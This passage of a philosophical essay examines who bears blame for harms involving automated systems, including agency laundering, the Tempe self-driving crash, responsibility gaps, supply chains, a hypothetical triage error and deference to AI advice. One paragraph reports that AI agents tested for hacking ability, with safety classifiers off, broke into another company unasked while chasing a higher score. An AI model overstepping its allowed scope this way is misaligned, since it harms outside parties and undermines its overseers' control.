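On this account, laundering has three conditions. The organisation must hand some of its power over an outcome to the technology. It must also present the technology, openly or by implication, as having qualities that make the results seem acceptable, such as neutrality or reliability. Finally, this must obscure the organisation's part in the outcome, so that people who are entitled to an explanation do not demand one or cannot get it. Using an algorithm is therefore not enough, and a hospital that relies on one but openly answers for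 its mistakes does not count as laundering.

Supporters of holding developers and deployers responsible cite the Houston school district, which used a private company's statistical model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores. A teacher who asked why they were losing their job could be told that the score was low, even though people in the district had decided how much the score should count. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores.

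The Tempe crash is not a clear case of agency laundering. Uber relied too heavily on its driver, but much of the blame directed at her came from the police chief and the prosecutors. naviHealth would be a better example if its length-of-stay estimates decided in practice when coverage ended, which is still in dispute.

### Negligent operators and unforeseen uses

One objection is that some operators are negligent. Vasquez knew the rule against using a phone and, according to the NTSB, ignored it for most of an hour. If we blame the employer for every lapse in attention, careful operators get no credit and careless ones have less reason to improve.

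Defenders of operators reply that inattention is predictable. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Htin argues that a regulator who asks people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to fail.

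This is a good argument for blaming Uber, but it does not clear Vasquez. A company that knows some of its drivers will break a rule can be at fault for not preparing for it, and each driver who breaks the rule is also at fault. The NTSB seems generous in calling her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", because deciding to watch a show is different from letting one's mind wander after an hour of quiet driving.

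The other main objection is that developers cannot foresee every use of their systems. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot may not know that a housing office is using it to rank applicants. Htin accepts this and proposes dividing the duties. The deployer knows the setting, so it would have to design a job that a person can do and train staff for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that the system is robust and that people can oversee it. Both would monitor the system in use. Deployers would also report serious failures to a central database, so a failure that nobody could have foreseen would be foreseeable if it happened again.

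Htin would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help victims who cannot examine how the system works. But a developer might come to use the paperwork to protect itself from blame, much as Green says agencies use human review. Charlotte Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* goes further and proposes a regulatory scheme that shifts liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, who make the choices that shape an AI product.

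The objection about unforeseen uses is a weak defense for Uber, which built the system, chose the route and employed the driver. Its cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

### A test for blame in the Tempe case

After an accident, safety specialists sometimes use a "substitution test", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether someone else with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual is probably a mistake. The test is more useful here if we also apply it to the company.

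Suppose first that everything about Uber stays the same but an ordinarily conscientious driver is in the seat. That driver might still glance at the tablet at the wrong moment and hit Herzberg, and it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them. But they would not stream television throughout the trip, and by the NTSB's estimate they would probably have seen her in time. Uber caught 18 drivers using phones, so Vasquez's behaviour was not unique, but this is better evidence that Uber had been warned than that she was innocent.

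If Vasquez had behaved exactly as she did but worked for a reasonably careful company, a colleague in the passenger seat might have shouted a warning or told her to put the phone away. A supervisor who watched the recordings might have taken her off the road weeks earlier. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. According to Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash, though its engineers wrote that version with the benefit of hindsight.

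Both parties fail the test. It is fair to blame Vasquez for not watching the road, but not for the changing labels, the silent one-second pause, the disabled brakes or the empty passenger seat, all of which Uber chose or accepted for its whole fleet. Her endangerment conviction fits her share of the blame better than the original homicide charge, because in Arizona endangerment means recklessly putting someone at risk and does not require causing a death. But the conviction came from a plea bargain, which did not decide how much blame each party bore, and no criminal court examined Uber's share. No trial established which phone Vasquez was looking at, either. If it was the one with her employer's messages, a conscientious driver might also have been looking down.

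## Responsibility gaps and divided responsibility

The driver and the company in the Tempe crash had each done something identifiably wrong, so the blame could be divided between them. Some philosophers argue that a learning system can cause harm when nobody has done anything wrong, which would leave a responsibility gap. Others think that many people are usually responsible, but they are spread across so many organisations that it is hard to find out what each one did.

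### The argument from learning machines

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual, or common knowledge, tells the operator what a device will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a machine that learns, Matthias thinks neither of them may have enough control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

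1. It is unjust to blame someone for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its training examples and its surroundings, so its manufacturer cannot predict or check everything it will do.
3. Its operator cannot predict this either, and often cannot supervise the system because it works too fast or uses information the operator lacks.
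4. Nobody else has more control than they do.
5. Therefore, for some of the harm these systems cause, it would be unjust to blame anyone.

In older software, a programmer wrote every instruction and could find and correct a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which people cannot read directly. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will eventually fall, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

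Many systems now in use, including much medical software, do not change between updates, so their developers can test the version that people will use, though not on every possible case.

The argument is weakest on what a person has to foresee. Matthias dismisses error rates because a statistic can't guarantee what will happen in a particular case, but people often answer for risks that they know only statistically. A drunk driver, for example, does not know whom they will hit. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that several kinds of AI failure are well known, including bias inherited from old data and confident fabrication, and argues that developers and deployers therefore have a duty to anticipate them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Harvard Magazine) recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could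 take a cut of workers' tips. No official wrote that answer, but the city could have expected a chatbot to get some of the law wrong.

One of Matthias's own examples also counts against his argument. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He says the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. That seems right, but only because the programmer made a defensible choice, so the example does not show that the programmer had no control.

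In a note to the same example, he sets aside decisions with a human in the loop. He writes that having an expert verify each diagnosis would be a "trivial solution", but the program is meant for places that have no expert. His argument therefore does not cover a doctor who could have examined the case and rejected the recommendation, though it does cover one who had to approve it without enough time or information, since that doctor's supervision is only nominal.

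### Autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that select their own targets:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot, because they built the weapon to make decisions that they do not control.
3. The officer who orders its use cannot, because the officer does not control whom it attacks.
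4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Matthias thought that society would not give up learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He considers blaming the officer anyway, but objects that officers would then sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Elish objects to moral crumple zones for much the same reason.

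Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, like someone signing a blank cheque. This would at least give victims somebody to question. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, and the proposal depends on the person being free to refuse. A general may have that freedom, but a nurse whose employer requires a signature on every recommendation probably does not.

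### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, argued in 2021 that Matthias had described only one of several gaps. They distinguish four:

- In a *culpability gap*, a system contributes to a wrong and nobody is to blame for it. This is the gap that worried Matthias.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own part in a decision, as when a reviewer's only reason for a discharge date is that a program produced it.
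- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. The Houston teachers whose school district used secret scores were in this position.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duties to others, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. This gap can exist before any harm occurs.

Adding a person to the process can close one gap and leave the others open. If a caseworker approves a refusal without reading the file, the applicant has someone to blame but still has no explanation. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) observes that the debate about AI has focused on who is the author of an act and, to some extent, on who must justify it. Duties of care, which matter most for the active gap, have received less attention.

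### Replies to the gap argument

Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's premise that the officer lacks control. Commanders can be responsible for what soldiers do under their orders, even though soldiers make their own decisions. Himmelreich argues that commanding an autonomous weapon can also give a person enough control to be responsible. His argument applies fairly well to a hospital manager who decides whether staff will use a program and for which patients, but it gives much less reason to think that the nurse who has to use it is responsible.

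Daniel Tigard thinks our practices of holding others responsible, which include demanding answers and correcting behaviour as well as blaming, are flexible enough to cover AI systems. We can inspect a program, restrict it or retrain it. But if an injured patient wants somebody to admit the wrong, retraining the program does not provide that, so Tigard's reply seems to offer something other than what was missing.

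Peter Königs asks believers in the responsibility gap to specify when it arises, which he thinks is harder than they suppose. He also doubts that a gap would matter much, and rejects Sparrow's claim that it would make a war unjust. He has a point about the practical consequences, because the law can compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful without finding anyone blameworthy, though some victims want more than money.

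In later work, Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, namely those that arise in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. An example is deciding which of two patients gets the only intensive-care bed. Such choices weigh heavily on the people who make them, and he argues that handing some of them to machines could relieve that burden. The argument doesn't extend to a missed heart attack, because there was a right answer. Even in the case of the bed, somebody decided which patients the program would favour, and using the program may just hide that person's role.

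### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He would judge officials individually, by what each contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may have known nothing about it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an official who objected in the same way as one who went along.

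On Thompson's account, several people may deserve blame, but it is difficult to identify them and separate their contributions. Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to software in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. She, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisited all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), examining how machine learning has changed them.

The people who contribute to an automated system now often work for separate companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes exam-monitoring software sold to universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the facial recognition works badly for some groups, the monitoring will too. The university may notice that something is wrong but be unable to tell which company's component caused it or how to fix it.

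Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of the supply chain. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The developer does not know all the ways people will use its model, and the deployer cannot see how the developer trained or tested it. Often nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks, or controls enough of both to reduce them. The chain can also change from one run to the next, because one component's output may determine which component runs next.

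They conclude that typically no single party controls the whole chain, but not that nobody is responsible. Some companies, especially the few that dominate cloud computing, shape the results far more than others, while some only provide supporting services that make no real difference. They argue that accountability should follow what each party does, but offer no concrete method for working that out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests four criteria: how much a party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. It also warns that a risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and may not appear until someone uses the finished product.

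### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a perspective article published in the journal *PNAS*, offers a way to trace these contributions. He argues that machine learning cannot begin until a person has chosen a goal, and that people go on making choices until the system is in use and afterwards. He sorts these choices into five layers:

- **Layer 0, objective:** investors and developers decide what the system will optimise.
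- **Layer 1, training:** the developer selects the data, designs the model and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Layer 2, deployment:** a provider or deployer decides who will use the system, for what, and with which instructions and safeguards.
- **Layer 3, use:** the user decides what to ask or enter.
- **Layer 4, continuing care:** people watch for harm once the system is in use and correct it.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was really the party's own, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility the party should bear. A party is more to blame the more specifically it intended the result. Someone who wanted the harm is most to blame, followed by someone who knew it would happen, someone who was reckless, and someone who was merely negligent.

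He compares a language model to a die. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way has chosen the result. The maker of a fair die chooses the possible results and their odds, but not any particular roll. If a rare run of rolls would injure someone, the maker should have warned people or considered a safer design. Similarly, a developer chooses the process that makes some chatbot answers more likely than others, even though the developer doesn't choose the words of each answer. This is a good reply to Matthias, who treats the unpredictability of a single result as if it excused the whole design.

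Unexpected behaviour is the obvious test of this view. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked for an attack on another company. By Hilbert's account, OpenAI had switched off safety classifiers to measure raw capability, and the intrusion involved about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, in pursuit of a higher score. Hilbert holds that when unexpected behaviour serves a goal somebody set, setting that goal makes the person more responsible. He thinks the chain of responsibility would break only if a system replaced its own objective so thoroughly that no trace of a human goal remained, and he says no existing system can do that.

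Hilbert's unbroken chain of human choices behind every machine establishes only causal responsibility, which is less than he suggests. An investor who approved a sensible goal is part of the chain even though they did nothing wrong. Blame depends on who should have foreseen that kind of harm, which is a question more about knowledge than intention. Hilbert includes foreseeability in his framework, so a harm nobody could reasonably have foreseen may still leave a responsibility gap.

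The framework is also unclear about who is responsible for continuing care. Hilbert's summary of the layers assigns it to end users, consumers and operators, but elsewhere he describes a company's duty to monitor its systems after deployment. In a hospital, the answer could determine whether the nurse or the developer should have noticed a pattern of errors. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he has some stake in how courts treat these questions.

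### An invented triage error

Suppose that an emergency department uses a program to rank new patients from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait), and that a nurse must accept or change each ranking. A 54-year-old woman arrives with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. These can be signs of a heart attack, but the program ranks her 4 and the nurse accepts it. Two hours later she collapses in the waiting room. She survives, but her heart is permanently damaged. An investigation finds the following:

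| Layer | Party | Choice | What the party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer | Trained the program to reproduce nurses' past rankings | Past rankings include nurses' mistakes |
| Training | Developer | Did not measure accuracy separately for women | Heart attacks in women are easier to miss |
| Deployment | Software supplier | Left the program's confidence score off the nurse's screen | The developer had advised showing it |
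| Deployment | Hospital | Allowed two minutes per patient | Nurses had complained that this was too short |
| Use | Nurse | Accepted the ranking without ordering a heart tracing | Jaw pain can be a warning sign |
| Continuing care | Software supplier | Did not pass on a report of a similar error | Another hospital had sent the report four months earlier |

Matthias could correctly say that the developer did not choose a 4 for this patient and could not have predicted it, and that the nurse did not know the program was less reliable for women. But the developer could have foreseen that a program trained on past rankings would repeat past mistakes. Hilbert cites a well-known precedent from a study led by Ziad Obermeyer. A program for allocating extra medical care used patients' past costs as a measure of their needs, and as a result Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get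 the same help.

On the divided view, the supplier is probably the most to blame, because it had been told about this kind of error and did nothing. The hospital is to blame for ignoring its staff. The nurse's share depends on whether the nurse had any time in those two minutes to think about the jaw pain. If not, the nurse's approval was part of the cause but hardly a fault.

Suppose instead that the developer had tested the program on women and found no difference, the supplier had displayed a high confidence score, there had been no earlier report, and the nurse had ten minutes to examine the patient and did so competently. The patient's illness was so rare that almost any doctor would have missed it. Nobody did anything wrong, so there is no fault for the divided view to assign among them.

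This may not be a responsibility gap. Doctors sometimes miss rare illnesses without a computer, and when they have taken reasonable care, people usually call it a misfortune. Matthias likewise holds that when a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. A gap exists only when blame seems due, and the use of a program is not enough to make it seem due. Even if nobody is to blame for the first error, the parties acquire new duties once they learn of it. According to Blog of the APA, which draws on the philosopher Daryl Koehn, responsibility for unforeseeable outcomes shifts into duties of response. If the developer does nothing and the program makes the same error with another patient, the developer can no longer plead ignorance.

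### Whether dividing responsibility closes the gap

Dividing responsibility among six parties need not leave each with only a sixth of the blame, because shares of blame, unlike payments toward a bill, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Two people who together push a stranger off a bridge are each fully to blame. Similarly, in the triage case, the hospital's decision to rush its nurses does not make the supplier any less at fault for ignoring a warning.

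The case is harder when every fault is small. Suppose the developer's testing was slightly thin, the screen slightly unclear and the nurse slightly hurried, and the patient would have been treated in time if any one of these had been a little better. The people responsible each deserve mild criticism, yet the patient has lost part of her heart function. Some of this mismatch between fault and harm is bad luck, as when two drivers look away for a second and only one kills someone. But a hospital that combines a program, a screen and a time limit should expect small weaknesses to add up. If it gave nobody the job of checking how the three worked together, the hospital is responsible for that more serious fault.

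This reply works less well further up the supply chain, where perhaps no company can see the whole system. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* suggests requiring, as a condition of deployment, a document that identifies who is responsible for each stage, including integration, local testing, monitoring and incident review. The document would also identify who can suspend the system and where one party's duties pass to another. In the triage case, it might have made clear that the supplier had to forward the other hospital's report. But the nurse would still have had only two minutes, and naming the nurse in the document could create another moral crumple zone.

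Dividing responsibility therefore closes many apparent gaps, but only when investigators can find out who chose what and what they knew at the time. The triage case is easy to analyse because its facts are stipulated. A real patient might know only that she waited two hours. The hospital might not know how the developer had chosen its objective, and the developer might never learn what the nurse saw on the screen. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little even about which organisations depend on which. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Harvard Magazine that one AI agent may distribute a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

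To address the problem of proof, Hilbert would have the law presume that a system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company has to show it took adequate care. He also points to shared compensation funds. The US fund for vaccine injuries makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Either approach could compensate the triage patient. But a presumption against the developer would not reveal that the supplier withheld a warning, and a fund could pay her without anyone looking into it. Investigators need evidence from the time of the decision to blame the right people. Cobbe and colleagues note that the same application may rely on different companies the next time it runs.

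## When deferring to a recommendation is reasonable

People routinely defer to mechanics and weather forecasters, and would often do worse if they insisted on judging for themselves. Similarly, if an automated system is more accurate than the person using it, deferring may be the sensible choice, and it is then harder to blame that person when the system is wrong. This view differs from those of professional codes and defenders of operators, which both assume that something has gone wrong when a person relies on a system unchecked, whether through a breach of duty or as the predictable result of bad working conditions.

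### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directives then replace some of their own reasons rather than adding to them, which philosophers call *preemption*. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. She argued that if people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority, they should adopt its belief and stop weighing their other reasons, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing whether they are in a hurry.

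The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who first makes up their own mind and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. They make mistakes at the authority's rate when they follow it but at their own, higher rate when they still go against it, so only complete deference brings them up to the authority's level. Zagzebski cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green on only about three-quarters of their guesses and are right about 62.5% of the time.

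Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this does not show that anyone should set their own reasons aside. A person could still weigh everything but give the authority's answer so much weight that it always outweighs the rest. Following an authority every time is also not the best policy, because someone who follows it except when certain that it is wrong will do better. Zagzebski accepts that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may lose their authority. But Lackey points out that a patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by weighing it against what they already know.

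Lackey seems right about this, provided people are certain only when they have good reason to be. Raz also assumes the person has no other relevant information, which is rarely true of a doctor with a patient in the room.

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony as evidence. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague who has seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, the colleague is reliable, and the oncologist's belief is reasonable, but she cannot answer any questions about the diagnosis or justify it to the patient. A decision-maker who defers to a program can easily end up in the same position.

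Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adapts the weighing view to AI. A user should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account.

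In a routine case, none of these exceptions applies and the user defers, as Zagzebski would recommend. In practice, Lange's user differs only in having to stay alert for them.

### A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens examined a hard case for both views in 2020. A doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, but a program gives a different diagnosis with similar confidence. The two figures may not be comparable, because neural networks are often overconfident and people's reports of their own confidence are unreliable in other ways. The doctor could discuss the case with a colleague until one of them noticed a mistake, but many programs give no reasons to discuss. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes combining the two opinions in a way that amounts to averaging the probabilities, which would produce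 a tie in this case.

Grote and Berens write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", since the program has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, therefore count them among the defenders of deference. But Grote and Berens also think that doctors cannot yet assess how reliable such a program is, so the decision to defer lacks proper support, and they leave the disagreement unresolved. They say the right decision would be clear if the doctor's and the program's confidence figures were both accurate. Records of how often each has been right can serve the same purpose.

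### The chance that the system is right

Suppose that a doctor and a program answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. Both answers are equally likely to be correct, and the doctor's errors are independent of the program's. The program is right 95% of the time. The doctor is right on 80% of difficult scans and 98% of clear ones. For 1,000 scans of each kind, the expected results are:

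| | Difficult scans | Clear scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 931 |
| Only the program right | 190 | 19 |
| Only the doctor right | 40 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that the program is right when they disagree | 190/230, about 83% | 19/68, about 28% |

The doctor should therefore defer on difficult scans and override on clear ones, although the program is equally accurate on both.

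If the program is right with probability *s* and the person with probability *p*, the chance that the program is right when they disagree is *s*(1 − *p*) / [*s*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *s*)]. This is more than half whenever *s* is greater than *p*, so the person should follow whichever of the two is more accurate on cases of that kind.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga explains why *p* has to come from the person's record and not from how convincing their reasoning feels this time. He imagines two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races and disagree about who won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in every such dispute, then after enough disputes that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga calls this absurd. He holds that your confidence should equal the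 chance of being right that you would have given yourself before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement.

Whether deferring is reasonable can depend partly on how strange the other answer looks. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably favour their own figure, because people who find an answer that absurd are usually right. The same reasoning justifies treating clear scans separately, but only if the doctor really is right about 98% of the scans that seem clear.

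The table also counts against preemption. On difficult scans, the doctor and the program agree 770 times and are right 760 of those times (98.7%). A doctor who had replaced their own reasons with the program's answer would be entitled to only 95% confidence. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, similarly objects that preemption gives problematic results when the person and the authority already agree.

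If the two answers are not equally likely, the program's chance of being right in a disagreement depends on which answer it gives. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that the program's 95% accuracy and the doctor's 80% accuracy are the same for sick and healthy patients. The program is right about 35% of the time when only it detects the disease, and about 98% of the time when only the doctor does. Even so, a 35% chance of a serious disease is often reason enough to order another test, because missing the disease may be much worse than a false alarm.

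### Shared errors and private information

A program that has learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose the doctor and the program are both wrong on 40 of the 1,000 difficult scans instead of 10, with their overall accuracy unchanged. They now disagree only 170 times, and the program is right in 160 of those cases (94%). The rule about whom to follow is the same, but the doctor is less useful as a safeguard. Even a doctor who knew when to override the program could catch only 10 of its 50 errors, down from 40. Agreement is also less reassuring, because when the two agree they are wrong about 5% of the time instead of 1.3%. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that calls such mistaken agreement "false confirmation", and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a wrong diagnosis.

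*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems beat 85% of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the AI made different mistakes.

Private information can reverse the decision to defer. Elga imagines someone who has been secretly seeding the clouds and hears a trusted forecaster put the chance of rain at 5%. This person should consider what the forecaster would think if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure.

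The same reasoning applies to the scans. When the doctor and the program disagree about a difficult scan, the odds are 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1, that the program is right. If the doctor then learns something about the patient that is ten times as likely to be true if the program is wrong as if it is right, the odds fall to 0.475 to 1, and the program's chance of being right falls to about 32%. Any new fact with a ratio above 4.75 would justify an override. An ordinary conversation with the patient doesn't count as new if the doctor's 80% record already reflects the benefit of talking to patients.

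Another doctor's opinion can also count as new information. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a second physician should give an opinion whenever a diagnostic program contradicts the physician in charge. If the second physician is also right 80% of the time and judges independently, an opinion that sides with the first physician lowers the program's chance of being right from 83% to 54%, and one that sides with the program raises it to 95%. A second opinion is therefore worth having on a difficult scan, but two doctors who both disagree with the program should still not be confident that it is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues add that in an emergency there may be no time to ask for a second opinion.

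### Decisions without a single right answer

The calculation assumes that one answer is correct, which is not true of many decisions people make with automated advice. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and has had bad experiences with these drugs. The doctor may accept everything the program reports about the scan and still judge that bleeding is the worse risk. The doctor might settle on a short course of the drug, which follows the recommendation only in part.

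*German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports a survey that asked what should happen when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment. Of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. Favouring the physician is defensible for treatment, where the patient's wishes matter, but it would be a mistake for reading a scan whenever the algorithm was more accurate.

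In some decisions, it is reasonable to defer to a recommendation on one question but not on another. A naviHealth coordinator could reasonably defer to a well-tested forecast of how long similar patients stay in a nursing home. But the forecast would not show whether Frances Walter, who could not dress herself, still needed care on the 17th day.

### Responsibility for the errors that deference lets through

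Someone who always defers to a system that is right 95% of the time will accept all 50 of its errors in 1,000 cases and sign off on each one. Overriding the system at every disagreement would be worse, because a doctor who is right 80% of the time would then make 200 errors, as many as without the system. In discussing physicians, *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* says that recommendations must be accurate and must also change people's minds when those people are wrong.

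A doctor who can tell clear cases from difficult ones can do better than either policy. A doctor who is right 80% of the time overall might be right on 98% of the clear half of the cases and 62% of the difficult half. If the doctor relies on their own judgment for the clear half and defers on the rest, the expected number of errors is 10 on the clear half and 25 on the difficult half. The total of 35 is 15 fewer than with constant deference. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can sort cases this well.

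A reasonable policy may excuse a single error. In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè discusses theories that tell people to follow an imperfect procedure because it gives the best results in the long run. Deferring to an accurate system is a procedure of this kind. On the difficult half, the doctor cannot tell which 25 recommendations are wrong, and guessing would harm more patients than it helped, so it would be unfair to blame the doctor for one of those errors. Berz notes that the test in English negligence law is also whether a choice was reasonable, not whether it turned out to be right.

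The excuse does not cover the 25 errors on the clear half, because the doctor would have recognised nearly all of them by looking. A doctor who had time to look and did not is at fault.

An affected person might object that they were owed a judgement about their own case, not a policy that works on average. The objection is strongest when the system works well on average but badly for a particular group. Suppose the program is right for only 75% of one-tenth of patients and for about 97% of the others. It is still right 95% of the time overall, but half of its errors now fall on that tenth. A doctor who is right 80% of the time for everyone should override it for those patients. If the doctor could not have known this, whoever failed to test for it or to pass on the result is to blame.

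Some systems may also outperform the decision-maker on every kind of case the decision-maker can recognise. The best policy would then be to approve every recommendation unless some new fact came up. The decision-maker could hardly be blamed for following that policy, but their approval would protect almost nobody. An organisation that presented this approval as a check on the system would be misleading the people affected, and it should answer for the 50 errors itself.

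### What a decision-maker needs to know

Raz held that people are justified in following an authority only if they can know that it is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but a similar condition is hard to avoid for automated recommendations. A person who defers to an accurate system without any evidence of its accuracy has not acted responsibly, because they were only lucky that it was accurate.

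The evidence for deferring to a system has to concern cases like the one the decision-maker faces. Berz points out that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and that developers rarely publish figures that would allow the comparison. Decision-makers also need to know their own record, which is often harder to find. For example, a caseworker who refuses someone a benefit may never learn whether the refusal was correct.

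Writers disagree about whether the person must also understand how the system reached its answer. Berz argues that doctors should have no legal duty to follow a recommendation that they cannot interpret in clinical terms. Lange cites the opposing view that trust in an AI system depends on its reliability and does not necessarily require transparency. The calculation partly supports that view, since it uses only records of accuracy. But a doctor also has to know what information the program had, or they cannot tell whether it already had a particular fact about the patient. A list of the program's inputs might be enough, even if nobody could explain how it combined them.

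Lange concludes that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical-imaging programs come close after rigorous clinical testing. Often the obstacle is missing evidence rather than poor performance. For example, an outside physician had no published study to justify deferring to nH Predict.

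## How often people catch a system's errors

People who want to defer to a system on difficult cases and decide clear ones themselves have to notice when its recommendation in a clear case is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people notice such errors, first with pilots and more recently with doctors and programmers. In most of these experiments, people accepted errors that many of them would have avoided without the system. But how often people accept errors varies widely between tasks, and they also reject good advice.

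### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an *error of omission* by missing a problem that the system did not report, such as a tumour the software left unmarked. They make an *error of commission* by following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error in flight simulators. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other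 instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid therefore reduced total errors but introduced some that the students would rarely have made alone. An organisation may reasonably accept that trade-off, but it then shares responsibility for the new errors.

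On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors either.

Professionals also miss a system's errors. In the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias*. The pilots missed roughly half of the problems that the automation failed to report. Pilots also shut down an engine after a false fire warning that other instruments contradicted, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

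### The attention account

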